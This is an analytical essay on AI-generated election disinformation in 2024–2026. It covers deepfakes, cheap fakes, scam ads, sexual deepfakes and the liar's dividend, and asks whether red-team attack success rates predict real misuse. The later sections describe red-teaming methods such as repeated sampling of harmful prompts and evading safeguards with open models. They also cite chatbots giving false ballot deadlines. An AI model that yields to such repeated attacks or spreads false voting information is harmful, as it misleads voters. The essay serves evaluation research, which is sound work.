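*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a video from the 2026 campaign in which a conservative nonprofit showed Talarico in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. People watched it millions of times. Few can have believed that he really recorded the song, but some may have believed that it described his views.

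The best measurement of how common such material is comes from Canada's federal election of April 2025. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-image detector on images in 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit over about a week. It flagged 5.9% of the images. Just under half of these were harmless jokes, illustrations or pictures with no political content. On X, 7.9% of the images were AI-made, but they received 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%.

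The detector was fairly reliable. In a check on similar images, it caught about 78% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. If it performed equally well on the full set, the true share of AI images was about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight flagged images was real. Livernoche and colleagues used a language model to classify the purpose of each post. Those classifications are less certain, because the difference between mockery and defamation is partly subjective.

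Invented scenes that looked like news photographs are one exception to this reassuring picture. They were less common than jokes, but they got more views than most other political fakes. This is closer to what the planners had feared, and it suggests that they were right to care about convincing fakes.

In the Lux Capital game, Russia or Iran distorts a joke video, so the designers foresaw that a joke's meaning could change as it spread. But they gave the damaging step to a foreign state, while in the Swift case a presidential candidate took that step from his own account.

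### Fakes made without AI

The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh cheap fakes were over 20 times as common. Kapoor and Narayanan, who collected these figures, mention a video of Harris slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words.

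Counting only AI items and cheap fakes, AI's share was about 12% in the United States, 9% in India and less than 5% in Bangladesh. Before the European elections, AI accounted for about 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers identified, which is close to the Bangladesh figure. These figures cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, and they can often debunk an old photograph with a false caption easily because a reverse image search turns up the original. AI's true share may therefore be somewhat higher, but the figures would have to be very wrong for AI to have been the main source of false pictures and videos in 2024.

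The exercises included some deception without AI, such as Arizona's strip-club rumour and the forged documents in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's 2020 scenario, but they gave it too little weight, at least in those advertised as being about AI. If Arizona's organisers had followed the American ratio, seven of every eight fake images or videos would have been made without AI.

Tests of AI models could not have corrected this, because testing an image generator does not involve genuine videos that someone has slowed down.

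How much the imbalance mattered depends on what the players learned. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she knew a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was false because The New York Times, CNN and the BBC would all have reported it if it were real. That reasoning works just as well on a cheap fake, as does checking the colour of a ballot envelope, but looking for distorted hands or odd lip movements doesn't. Some fact-checking groups in Taiwan had trained the public to look for signs of AI, and people with only that training might be more inclined to trust a misleading video if they found none.

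Tech policy researchers have drawn a similar lesson for the law. One of them, Brennen, told Michigan Public that rules against deceptive ads should apply equally whether the fake was made with AI, Photoshop or an actor.

### Politicians' faces in scams

Only four of the 78 cases on WIRED's list are financial scams, but the list undercounts them. Fenimore Harper, a British communications firm, found more than 100 deepfake video ads impersonating Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on Facebook in one month around the start of 2024. They promoted a bogus investment scheme and may have reached as many as 400,000 people. People who compile such lists probably miss scams because they look for political messages and because victims are more likely to complain to a bank or the police.

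One of the Sunak ads opened with a fake BBC news report about a scandal involving him. The scammers presumably wanted money and had no interest in the election, but they still spread a false story about a prime minister in an election year. Fraud and political disinformation are therefore harder to separate than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest when they set scams aside as a different problem.

They argue persuasively that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, whereas political misinformation mostly works on people who already agree with it and will accept something crude. If that is right, scammers gain more from better deepfakes than propagandists do. Fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan and India told Daepp and colleagues that they were seeing more AI fraud.

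None of the published election scenarios included scammers using a politician's face to steal from voters. The Lux Capital game had attackers who wanted money, and Arizona's workers practised against phishing, but the planners of both exercises focused on the election's own systems and information. This omission is easier to defend than the others, because an election office can do little about an investment scam. The large platforms are better placed to act, and the European Commission could have included such a scam in its stress test.

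### Sexual deepfakes of women in politics

WIRED's list has only one pornographic deepfake of a politician. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, published a far more thorough search. It found more than 35,000 mentions of nonconsensual sexual images of 26 members of Congress on deepfake websites. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, although women held only a little over a quarter of the seats.

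The figure can't be turned into a worldwide total, because it counts mentions rather than separate images and the search covered only one legislature. But the comparison with WIRED's list shows how badly a search for election stories can miss this kind of abuse, because victims have good reasons not to publicise it and journalists have good reasons not to link to it.

The problem predated 2024. Daepp and colleagues mention a YouTuber arrested in Taiwan in 2021 for selling pornographic deepfakes of politicians and other public figures. They suggest that reporting on the case helped make people there aware of the legal risks of creating fakes.

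Such images can do harm even if they don't mislead voters. A woman who knows she will probably be targeted with them if she stands for office may decide not to stand, and her decision wouldn't show up in any count of fakes or votes. It is reasonable to fear that women are being deterred this way, but the American Sunlight Project's count doesn't measure how many have given up politics for that reason.

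The published exercises contain no scenario of this kind. The European Commission's stress test came nearest and deserves partial credit for including harassment that silences people among its six tactics. Three of the Arizona organisers' nine scenarios involved harassment, but of election offices. The public tests of image generators before the vote focused on election lies. AI companies may have tested for sexual images privately, but a well-known chatbot's refusal would not protect a politician from someone using a specialised tool.

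### Real footage called fake

On 7 August 2024 thousands of people greeted Harris at an airport near Detroit, where journalists from several organisations photographed and filmed them. Four days later Trump wrote that nobody had been there and that her campaign had used AI to create the crowd. This was the year's best-known attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. The attempt was unusually weak because so many people had recorded the scene from different angles. A politician filmed by one person in a private room could make the same claim with much less risk of being disproved.

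Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he considers this a bigger danger than people being duped by fakes. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who think the alarm about AI misinformation is overdone, include the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may decide they can't know what to believe, and so believe nothing.

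Experiments support part of this concern. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. When people had read about the scandal, the false denial left the politician with more support than apologising or saying nothing did. The denial made no clear difference when people had watched a video of the scandal.

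That is reassuring about video, but most of the evidence dates from before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake. People who have since watched fake videos of Ossoff in a beauty salon and Talarico with a crayon may be readier to believe a politician who disowns a genuine recording. Repeating the experiment now would show whether video is still as hard to disown. The original was also a survey, so it didn't test what happens when a party or friendly broadcaster repeats the denial for days.

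Four years before the Detroit claim, the Alliance for Securing Democracy presented a scenario in which the fictional President Robertson dismissed a real video as a forgery. The scenario closely matched the later event in both the tactic and the actor, a president or former president seeking another term. It did not involve AI, and its video was far more damaging than a picture of a crowd. Still, it is arguably one of the best examples of foresight among the scenarios published before 2024.

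The later exercises mostly taught players to doubt fakes rather than to recognize genuine recordings. In Arizona and at the White House, players had to respond to false recordings, and in Arizona they quickly learned to be suspicious. Neither published account describes a genuine recording that someone powerful dismissed as AI. The model tests had the same gap, because the Brennan Center's researchers asked chatbots whether AI-made images were authentic. That test couldn't measure how often a chatbot would call a genuine photograph fake, the mistake that would have helped Trump.

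## Why did the exercises misjudge the weights?

Planners mostly rehearsed hidden attacks by outsiders just before a vote, and spent little time on campaigns that used AI openly. Much of this emphasis came from the purpose of the drills and who took part. The general alarm about AI owed more to a mistaken belief that easily made content would reach a large audience. What people made with the tools depended heavily on what they stood to lose. Preparation also prevented some harm, but probably not enough to explain why so few damaging deepfakes appeared.

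### Drills need decisions

Tabletop exercises favour sudden attacks, however common slower or lawful uses turn out to be, because they last only a day or two and participants need decisions to make. A false court order on Election Day requires a county clerk to decide quickly what to do. A candidate's legal AI ad needs no response from the clerk, and a propaganda campaign that builds over months is hard to fit into an afternoon.

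The time spent on a threat in a drill is a poor guide to how likely the organisers thought it was. Lyngaas reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran more than two dozen drills with state and local officials in 2023. Yet *Don't Panic Yet* quotes the agency as saying that generative AI would "likely not introduce new risks" in 2024, although it might amplify existing ones. Officials can believe that and still think they should practise responding to a deepfake.

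The format of a drill explains why the scenarios were so sudden better than it explains why people expected so much from AI. Goldstein and colleagues, who were writing a research paper rather than running a drill, concentrated on slow campaigns of AI text. But the World Economic Forum's experts had no players to keep busy either, and more than half of them still picked AI-generated misinformation as a likely crisis for 2024.

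### Who was in the room

The White House players had practical reasons to rehearse against a Chinese attacker, regardless of how likely China was to attack. They were freer to speak out about a foreign government. Lyngaas reports that when an American might be involved, US officials worry about seeming to influence the election or restrict speech. Adam Hickey, who had worked on election security at the Justice Department, said that without virtually indisputable proof of a fake, officials would "be accused of weighing in on the election itself". The policy the players were testing also dealt only with foreign interference.

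Election staff in the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercise made a similar choice, setting aside deepfakes of candidates to avoid looking partisan. That was reasonable for them, but it left the subject to people who had few exercises of their own.

Exercises with a wider range of roles or guests tended to include threats that the others missed. In 2020, the Alliance for Securing Democracy had teams play Facebook and a campaign, and it rehearsed a president dismissing a real video as fake. The European Commission invited platforms and civil society groups, and the tactics in its exercise included harassment and networks of fake accounts. By contrast, the published accounts of the White House, Arizona and Bipartisan Policy Center exercises don't mention anyone who makes campaign ads for a living. Someone with that job could have pointed out that campaigns might buy airtime for AI videos.

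Half a dozen exercises can't prove that the choice of participants made the difference, because an organiser who already thinks broadly about threats will probably invite a broader group. But inviting more kinds of people is an easy remedy, and it was still needed in 2026. Bode and Groome describe research, presented just before the midterms, that found a growing need for coordination between election administrators, AI companies and civil society.

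### Cheap content, scarce attention

Some researchers had expected AI to matter less. Before the election year began, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, and they disputed three common claims.

The first claim was that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that anyone who wants misinformation can already find plenty, and that much of it goes unnoticed. A small group of very active people consumes most of it, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. More misinformation would matter only if these people wanted more than they could already find.

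They disputed the claim that AI would make misinformation more convincing, pointing out that Photoshop had long allowed people to make realistic fakes and that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI could also improve reliable news. Because misinformation is so much rarer than reliable news, they estimated that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much to outweigh that improvement.

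Suppose somebody reads 1,000 news items a month, 20 of them false. If AI makes the false items 10% more appealing, this person might read two more of them. If it makes the 980 reliable items just 1% more appealing, the person reads about ten more of those. This calculation is useful for thinking about someone's overall news diet, but it treats all items as equally important. A false polling date can cause somebody to miss the vote, even if they also read ten more accurate stories about other subjects.

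The last claim was that AI would tailor messages to each voter. Simon, Altay and Mercier answered that AI doesn't make those messages cheaper to deliver, and that targeted political ads usually have small effects.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also start from demand but focus on who believes a false story. They argue that misinformation works mainly on people who already agree with its message. Those people will accept a crude fake, and people on the other side will reject even a very good one, so making the fake more realistic gains little with either group. Carl Miller of the think tank Demos made a similar point in CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), saying that influence operations "agree with people's worldviews, flatter them, confirm them" and then try to exploit that.

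The sceptics were largely right about 2024. *Don't Panic Yet*, in which Simon and Altay returned to the subject in 2025, cites a study of WhatsApp in India that found AI content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts reported that AI misinformation made up 1.35% of its 1,695 fact-checks. Simon and Altay had predicted this outcome, so they had some stake in confirming it, but the figures came from other people.

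Low counts alone don't show that weak demand was the reason. Creators might have feared prosecution, or AI companies might have blocked them. Cases where AI content was plentiful are a better test. The covert networks that OpenAI stopped in 2024 produced articles and comments that hardly anyone reacted to. During Canada's 2025 election, AI images on X received far fewer views than expected given how many there were. In both cases, people were able to make and post the material, but few others looked at it.

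Reaching a large audience doesn't necessarily persuade many people. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. These results are less informative about fakes that people mistake for news, because viewers usually know an ad is trying to persuade them.

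The scripts don't show whether the planners themselves overestimated how far fakes would spread, because a drill needs a fake that has already spread. Statements from outside the scripts are better evidence. One US official familiar with the White House drill told CNN that the danger was "the speed and the volume" with which adversaries could flood the information environment. *Don't Panic Yet* quotes an expert working group whose members all admitted that they had expected AI to play a bigger role in 2024, so the mistake was evidently common among people who followed the subject closely.

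Simon and Altay suggest several reasons: technology companies benefit from claims that their products are powerful, bold warnings attract attention, and computer scientists were heard more than researchers who study persuasion. All are plausible, but Simon and Altay don't test how much each contributed.

### Where the demand argument runs out

The argument from demand applies to political stories that people want to believe, but much less to false instructions. Nobody has a partisan reason to want the wrong polling hours, and a clerk obeys a cloned voice because it sounds like the boss. Kramer's robocall used the voice of a president whom many recipients supported to tell them something they had no particular wish to hear. The failure of AI propaganda is therefore poor evidence that Arizona's organisers overrated attacks on election offices.

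The sceptics also acknowledge limits to their arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan write that their analysis may apply best to close, polarised races in which the leading parties can reach voters about equally well. Romania's 2024 election, in which a candidate far behind in most polls came first, doesn't fit that description. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

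American campaigns bought few AI ads in 2024 even though they could pay for an audience, so difficulty reaching people can't explain why they bought so few. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a Federal Election Commission figure of more than $15 billion for total spending in that election cycle. Only about $3 in every $1 million of that went to AI ads. Deck reported that spending on such ads had soared by the 2026 midterms.

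Campaigns' inexperience with AI may be part of the reason. A post-election report by Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, found that most campaign teams in 2024 used AI for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails. Many staff didn't know how to do more with it and had little guidance. If that was typical, the low spending in 2024 was temporary, and anyone who took it as proof that campaigns had no use for AI ads would have been badly wrong two years later.

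Chatbot errors are another problem for the 2023 forecast. Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set them aside because they saw no clear way for mistakes in answers to well-meaning users to spread and create a significant risk. But in July 2024, people copied Grok's false ballot deadlines into posts that reached millions.

By 2026 many voters were getting answers directly from AI. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. One in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source, which should limit its influence, but a voter checking a deadline may act on an answer without trusting chatbots much in general.

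Simon, Altay and Mercier also mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might pose as real people, form relationships with voters and then feed them misinformation, but they called this entirely speculative. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) describes a milder version, in which campaigns use AI to talk to voters, and warns that the AI may make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A campaign's chatbot is very different from one posing as a friend, so the footnote's scenario hasn't come true. Conversation could still weaken the argument from demand, because experiments have found that discussions with language models can significantly change people's opinions. However, the participants were paid, and it is unclear how many voters would choose to have such a discussion.

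### What creators had to lose

Daepp and colleagues argue that cost and distribution were not the main limits on deepfakes. Technologists told the researchers they avoided the safeguards in commercial tools by running open models on their own computers. Campaigns could get around distribution limits by hiring influencers, paying content farms for posts or messaging voters directly.

For many people in India, the bigger obstacle was the risk of being caught. An influencer said an arrest had made him more careful about the facts in his posts. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the founder of an AI start-up, signed an ethical pledge and began visibly watermarking his work after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. Balram Vishwakarma, who ran a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said he wouldn't get work again if people in his small industry found him doing something shady.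 Such people could sell campaigns AI content that was openly artificial or flattering with much less risk to themselves.

Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that fakes should be common among people who already break the law or have no public reputation to protect, even if they use the same tools. Scam ads and sexual deepfakes fit the prediction well, since both spread widely while political deepfakes stayed fairly rare, even though all three needed an audience and faced company safeguards. Demand explains part of the difference, because sexual images have a ready audience, but it is hard to see why scammers would have had an easier time than propagandists unless they had less to lose.

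The 2026 ads provide a second test. Daepp and colleagues predicted in 2025 that persuasive uses that carried little social penalty would spread, while hostile deepfakes would remain constrained. American campaigns then bought far more AI ads, many of them plainly artificial. These ads fit the prediction imperfectly, because most carried no AI disclaimer and a few could easily have misled viewers. Sponsors may have learned that the penalty for a misleading ad was smaller than Indian consultants had feared.

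The interviews are limited evidence because Daepp and colleagues spoke to creators only in India, where participants received between $100 and $400, and people are reluctant to tell researchers about illegal work. Fear of prosecution also can't explain the behaviour of foreign states, which are mostly beyond the reach of local courts. Lack of an audience explains their behaviour better. Kramer's case shows that fear of prosecution can fail to deter domestic actors too, although his false caller ID and his request to delete emails suggest that he knew the risk.

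The word "deepfake" may have kept planners from noticing these incentives. Daepp and colleagues argue that it led fact-checkers and officials to expect deception and to invest in detecting it. People looking for hidden fakes would have had little reason to ask what a campaign might do with AI under its own name. The planners were right about timing, however. In Taiwan and India, people mostly used deceptive deepfakes in short, tense periods such as the media blackout before a vote.

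### How much did preparation prevent?

Defenders of the exercises can argue that the feared attacks were rare because people prepared for them. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The New Republic listed its seven goals as prevention, provenance (showing where content came from), detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience.

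Signing an accord doesn't show that a company's tools have changed. In tests the Center for Countering Digital Hate published the next month, image generators often produced misleading election pictures. Refusals are better evidence that safeguards had some effect. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Biden and their running mates in the month before the US vote, and Meta's image generator rejected even more.

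Most of those requests were probably not attempted attacks. A determined propagandist could have used an open model, edited a real photograph or hired an actor, as the Russians behind the Bucks County video did. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of how cheaply people could make the same fakes without AI is strong evidence that refusals couldn't have stopped determined propagandists.

Refusals may have mattered more for casual users. Few of the ordinary people behind the UK campaign's viral AI posts would have bothered to install an open model. Daepp and colleagues likewise conclude that safeguards can restrain casual users but not skilled or well-funded ones. The companies therefore probably reduced the number of amateur fakes but did little to stop the foreign operations that the White House had rehearsed against.

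The case for American state laws is weaker. The study of nearly 13,000 candidates found little sign that such laws changed how much campaigns used AI, though it couldn't separate deceptive uses from other uses. California's labelling law took effect too late to affect the 2024 election. Laws seem to work best when creators believe somebody will enforce them, as many did in India.

Faster warnings are the most convincing example of preparation. In 2016 it took many months for states to learn that Russian hackers had scanned their computer systems, according to Lyngaas. In October 2024 federal agencies blamed Russia for the Bucks County video the day after it spread. Because they issued a joint statement, they also didn't have to settle who should take the lead, a question the White House drill had left open. But a warning can only limit the damage from a fake that already exists, so faster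 warnings don't explain why there were so few fakes.

The 2026 midterms were a rough test of what happens when defences weaken. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted a CNN report that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since the 2016 vote. DiMolfetta's *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (2026) described lawmakers' worries about the companies' safeguards, and Ahmed and Doyle found real improvement at only one of the firms they retested. Some defences remained, including a joint alert about AI-powered attacks on election officials and voters that the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued in October, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

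No surge in damage from hidden deepfakes is on record for 2026, even though the tools were better than in 2024 and communication between agencies was weaker. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a group that monitors harmful online content, found that the election results raised tensions within political communities but did not spur disruptive activity. This counts modestly against the strongest version of the prevention argument, that preparation was the main thing holding back hidden deepfakes in 2024. The evidence is limited because midterms are a less tempting target than a presidential election, officials may have remembered their earlier training, and weaker communication also makes attacks less likely to be recorded.

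A better comparison would count attempts separately from successes. Suppose attackers tried to fool 40 trained election offices and 40 similar untrained ones, and succeeded with 2 of the trained offices and 20 of the untrained ones. Training would have prevented about 18 successful attacks. If they tried only one office in each group, attacks were rare and training could have prevented at most one. Today's public record would look much the same in both cases because it contains few failed attempts.

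| What to compare | If preparation prevented harm | If planners overrated the threat | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained election offices | Many attempts, with more successes in untrained offices | Few attempts in either group | Nobody has counted the attempts |
| Image requests that AI companies refused | Many requests for deceptive election scenes | Mostly jokes and harmless pictures | Companies published only totals |
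| Hidden attacks in 2024 and 2026 | More successes as defences weakened | Little change | No surge on record, but monitoring was weaker too |

AI companies could make the second comparison now by taking a random sample of refused requests and sorting them by what people asked for. They would have to be careful about privacy, and a bare request for a picture of Trump wouldn't reveal what the person planned to do with it. A request for a picture of a candidate burning ballots would be more informative.

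Laws and safeguards are harder to judge because they may discourage people from trying at all. Researchers could study their effects by looking at what happens when a tool changes suddenly. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs after the company introduced a fee of about $1 a month, which tied each user to a payment account. The fee prevented some misuse if the total number of cloned voices also fell, but not if people merely switched to another tool.

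## Do red-team results predict misuse?

Misuse can rise or fall while a red-team score stays the same. ElevenLabs' monthly fee changed who was willing to make voice clones with its software but didn't change the quality of the clones, so a red team would probably have recorded the same score before and after the fee was introduced.

Exam designers look for two kinds of validity in a test. A test has content validity if its questions fairly sample the subject it is meant to cover, and predictive validity if its scores track a later outcome, as when people who do best on a driving test go on to have fewer crashes. Red teaming AI models before an election has content validity if the testers' requests resemble what people trying to disrupt the vote would ask for. It has predictive validity if the models with worse scores are later misused more.

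Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a political test with poor content validity. Other researchers had written 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, and reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the prompts on political activities. The Microsoft team read the ten political prompts and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on those prompts is poor evidence that anyone could misuse the models in politics.

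Tests also tend to cover threats that people already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, most of them fixed sets of test questions, and found that 170 covered only predefined risks. Only two were designed to look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Someone writing a typical benchmark in 2023 would have had no reason to include a campaign openly buying AI attack ads.

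Testing for the right threats doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In 2024, testers could have asked every image generator for pictures of torn-up ballots. The results would still not have predicted the Bucks County video of ballots being torn up, because its makers apparently hired an actor. Conversely, if a company is careless about safeguards in general, a test of how readily its model writes insults might predict how often people use it for election lies.

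Red-team results serve as a stand-in for real misuse, much as doctors often use blood pressure as a stand-in for the risk of a stroke. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) points out that a stand-in supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Evidence that AI tests do this is scarce. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found no clear agreement on how to deal with doubts about whether results apply outside the test.

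### From a success rate to a number of incidents

A simple formula shows what an attack success rate leaves out:

**expected incidents = attempts × success rate × share that reaches an audience**

Attempts are the number of times people ask a model for harmful material, and the last term is the share of the resulting material that anyone else sees. A red team measures only the success rate of requests it wrote itself.

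Yu and colleagues propose a version of the first half of this calculation, multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so the share it didn't refuse was about twice as high for hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Out of every 100,000 requests in real use, the model would therefore be expected to receive and not refuse about one involving self-harm and seven involving hate.

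The number of attempts can matter so much that the model with the lower success rate suffers more misuse. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Little-known image tool | Popular image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make election fakes | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate | 40% | 10% |
| Fakes made | 800 | 10,000 |
| Share that reaches an audience | 1% | 1% |
| Expected incidents | 8 | 100 |

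A red team would correctly report that the popular tool was four times harder to misuse, but that tool would still account for more than twelve times as many incidents. If the popular tool put a visible mark on its images, so that only 0.05% of the fakes reached an audience, its number of incidents would drop to five.

These three quantities also affect one another. Someone with a 10% chance of success on each try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A company that halves the chance of success on each try may therefore prevent very little misuse by people who keep trying.

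*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports real figures from OpenAI that show the same kind of reversal, but between types of content rather than between models. On prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the time for violence and 6.7% for sexual content. In real ChatGPT conversations, about 14 of every 100,000 replies contained prohibited violent content and about 110 contained prohibited sexual content. The most likely reason is that people ask for sexual content far more often.

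### When two success rates can be compared

Success rates might still be useful for ranking models, even if they can't predict the number of incidents. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons require the rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate to measure its quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method of attacking a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The study collected 392 answers to each harmful prompt with its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful, but it collected only one answer per prompt with the rival method. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. They compare this to testing a new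 drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate.

They also tried repeating harmful prompts with no trick. They asked a Llama 2 model each of 160 prompts 50 times, on a setting that made its answers highly varied, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on the same model. The small gap means little because the two studies used different judging systems, but much of the attacks' apparent power may come from repetition.

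For elections, the number of tries a red-team test should allow depends on the attacker. A paid propagandist can spend an afternoon on one picture, so the chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries is relevant. For a casual user who wants to annoy a relative, the success rate on a single try is more realistic. A report that gives a success rate without the number of tries allowed can't be used to estimate the risk from either attacker.

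Accurate measurement is also difficult, because mistakes in judging the answers can make equally safe models seem to differ in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers half the time, and an automated judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For one model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

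Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that researchers rarely explain what their judges should count as harmful. Of 76 papers on red teaming, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judging model decide what was harmful.

Wan and colleagues ran eight common judging methods on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under the same attack. A human reader had found similar rates of harmful answers, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. HarmBench's classifier, an AI model trained to spot harmful answers, rated Llama-2 worse (4.4% for Llama-2, 1.9% for Llama-3), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 worse (3.5% for Llama-2, 7.7% for Llama-3).

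Many of the errors involved misinformation, the category most relevant to elections. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 harmful answers from Llama-3, 14 of which answered requests for things like fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool sometimes flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and it had no category for misinformation. A model could therefore write a usable false story about a polling place and still pass. However, one person made the human labels, and all eight methods agreed on most of the answers (928 of 1,040).

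Red-team results also depend on what counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, which excluded an absurd story about pirates demanding somebody's underwear. The simplest method they tested counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. Under that rule, a model that wrote obvious election satire would look as dangerous as one that wrote false voting instructions.

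Kaur adds that a high success rate can make a test less informative. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on acceptably safe ones. The attack is then nine times as likely to fail on a safe model as on a dangerous one. But if it works 90% of the time on both, a failure provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

A test with no failures can be equally uninformative when the harm is rare. If a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, then under Kaur's formula a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to about 7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that red teams who find no risks haven't shown that the risks are low. This problem was less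 serious for election images in 2024, because the generators failed so often that even a small test would reveal the failures.

### Forecasting what a model will produce

A few researchers have tried to predict failures and then check the predictions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to forecast failures too rare to show up in a small test. They relied on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. It might refuse 999 times and comply once. Their method works as follows:

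1. Collect a test set of perhaps 1,000 requests of the same kind that people will make after release.
2. Estimate the chance that each request produces the harmful answer, either from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words or by sampling many answers. Call this chance *p*.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). For the most dangerous requests, the scores tend to form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare those requests are.
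4. Fit a line to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then predicts about 4.6% for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000. (Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds, from 6.9 to 4.6, 3.1 and 2.0.) The developer could therefore anticipate the higher risk without testing 100,000 requests.

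Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations of test size and release size they tried, the figure was 72%. That margin is generous, since any forecast from 0.1% to 10% would count as close if the true value were 1%. But the method underestimated the danger, which is the more harmful mistake, only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

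They also found that a harmful answer can become likely over many requests even when each request is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Another AI model, rather than a person, wrote the requests in this study, and it didn't learn from refusals. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, so the study couldn't show what happens when users change what they ask for. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would improve only the estimate of the success rate in the formula, and the number of attempts would still be unknown.

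Williams and colleagues instead used real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut each one off after a message from the user and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the prohibited or deceptive replies. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model, which let the researchers check the prediction directly.

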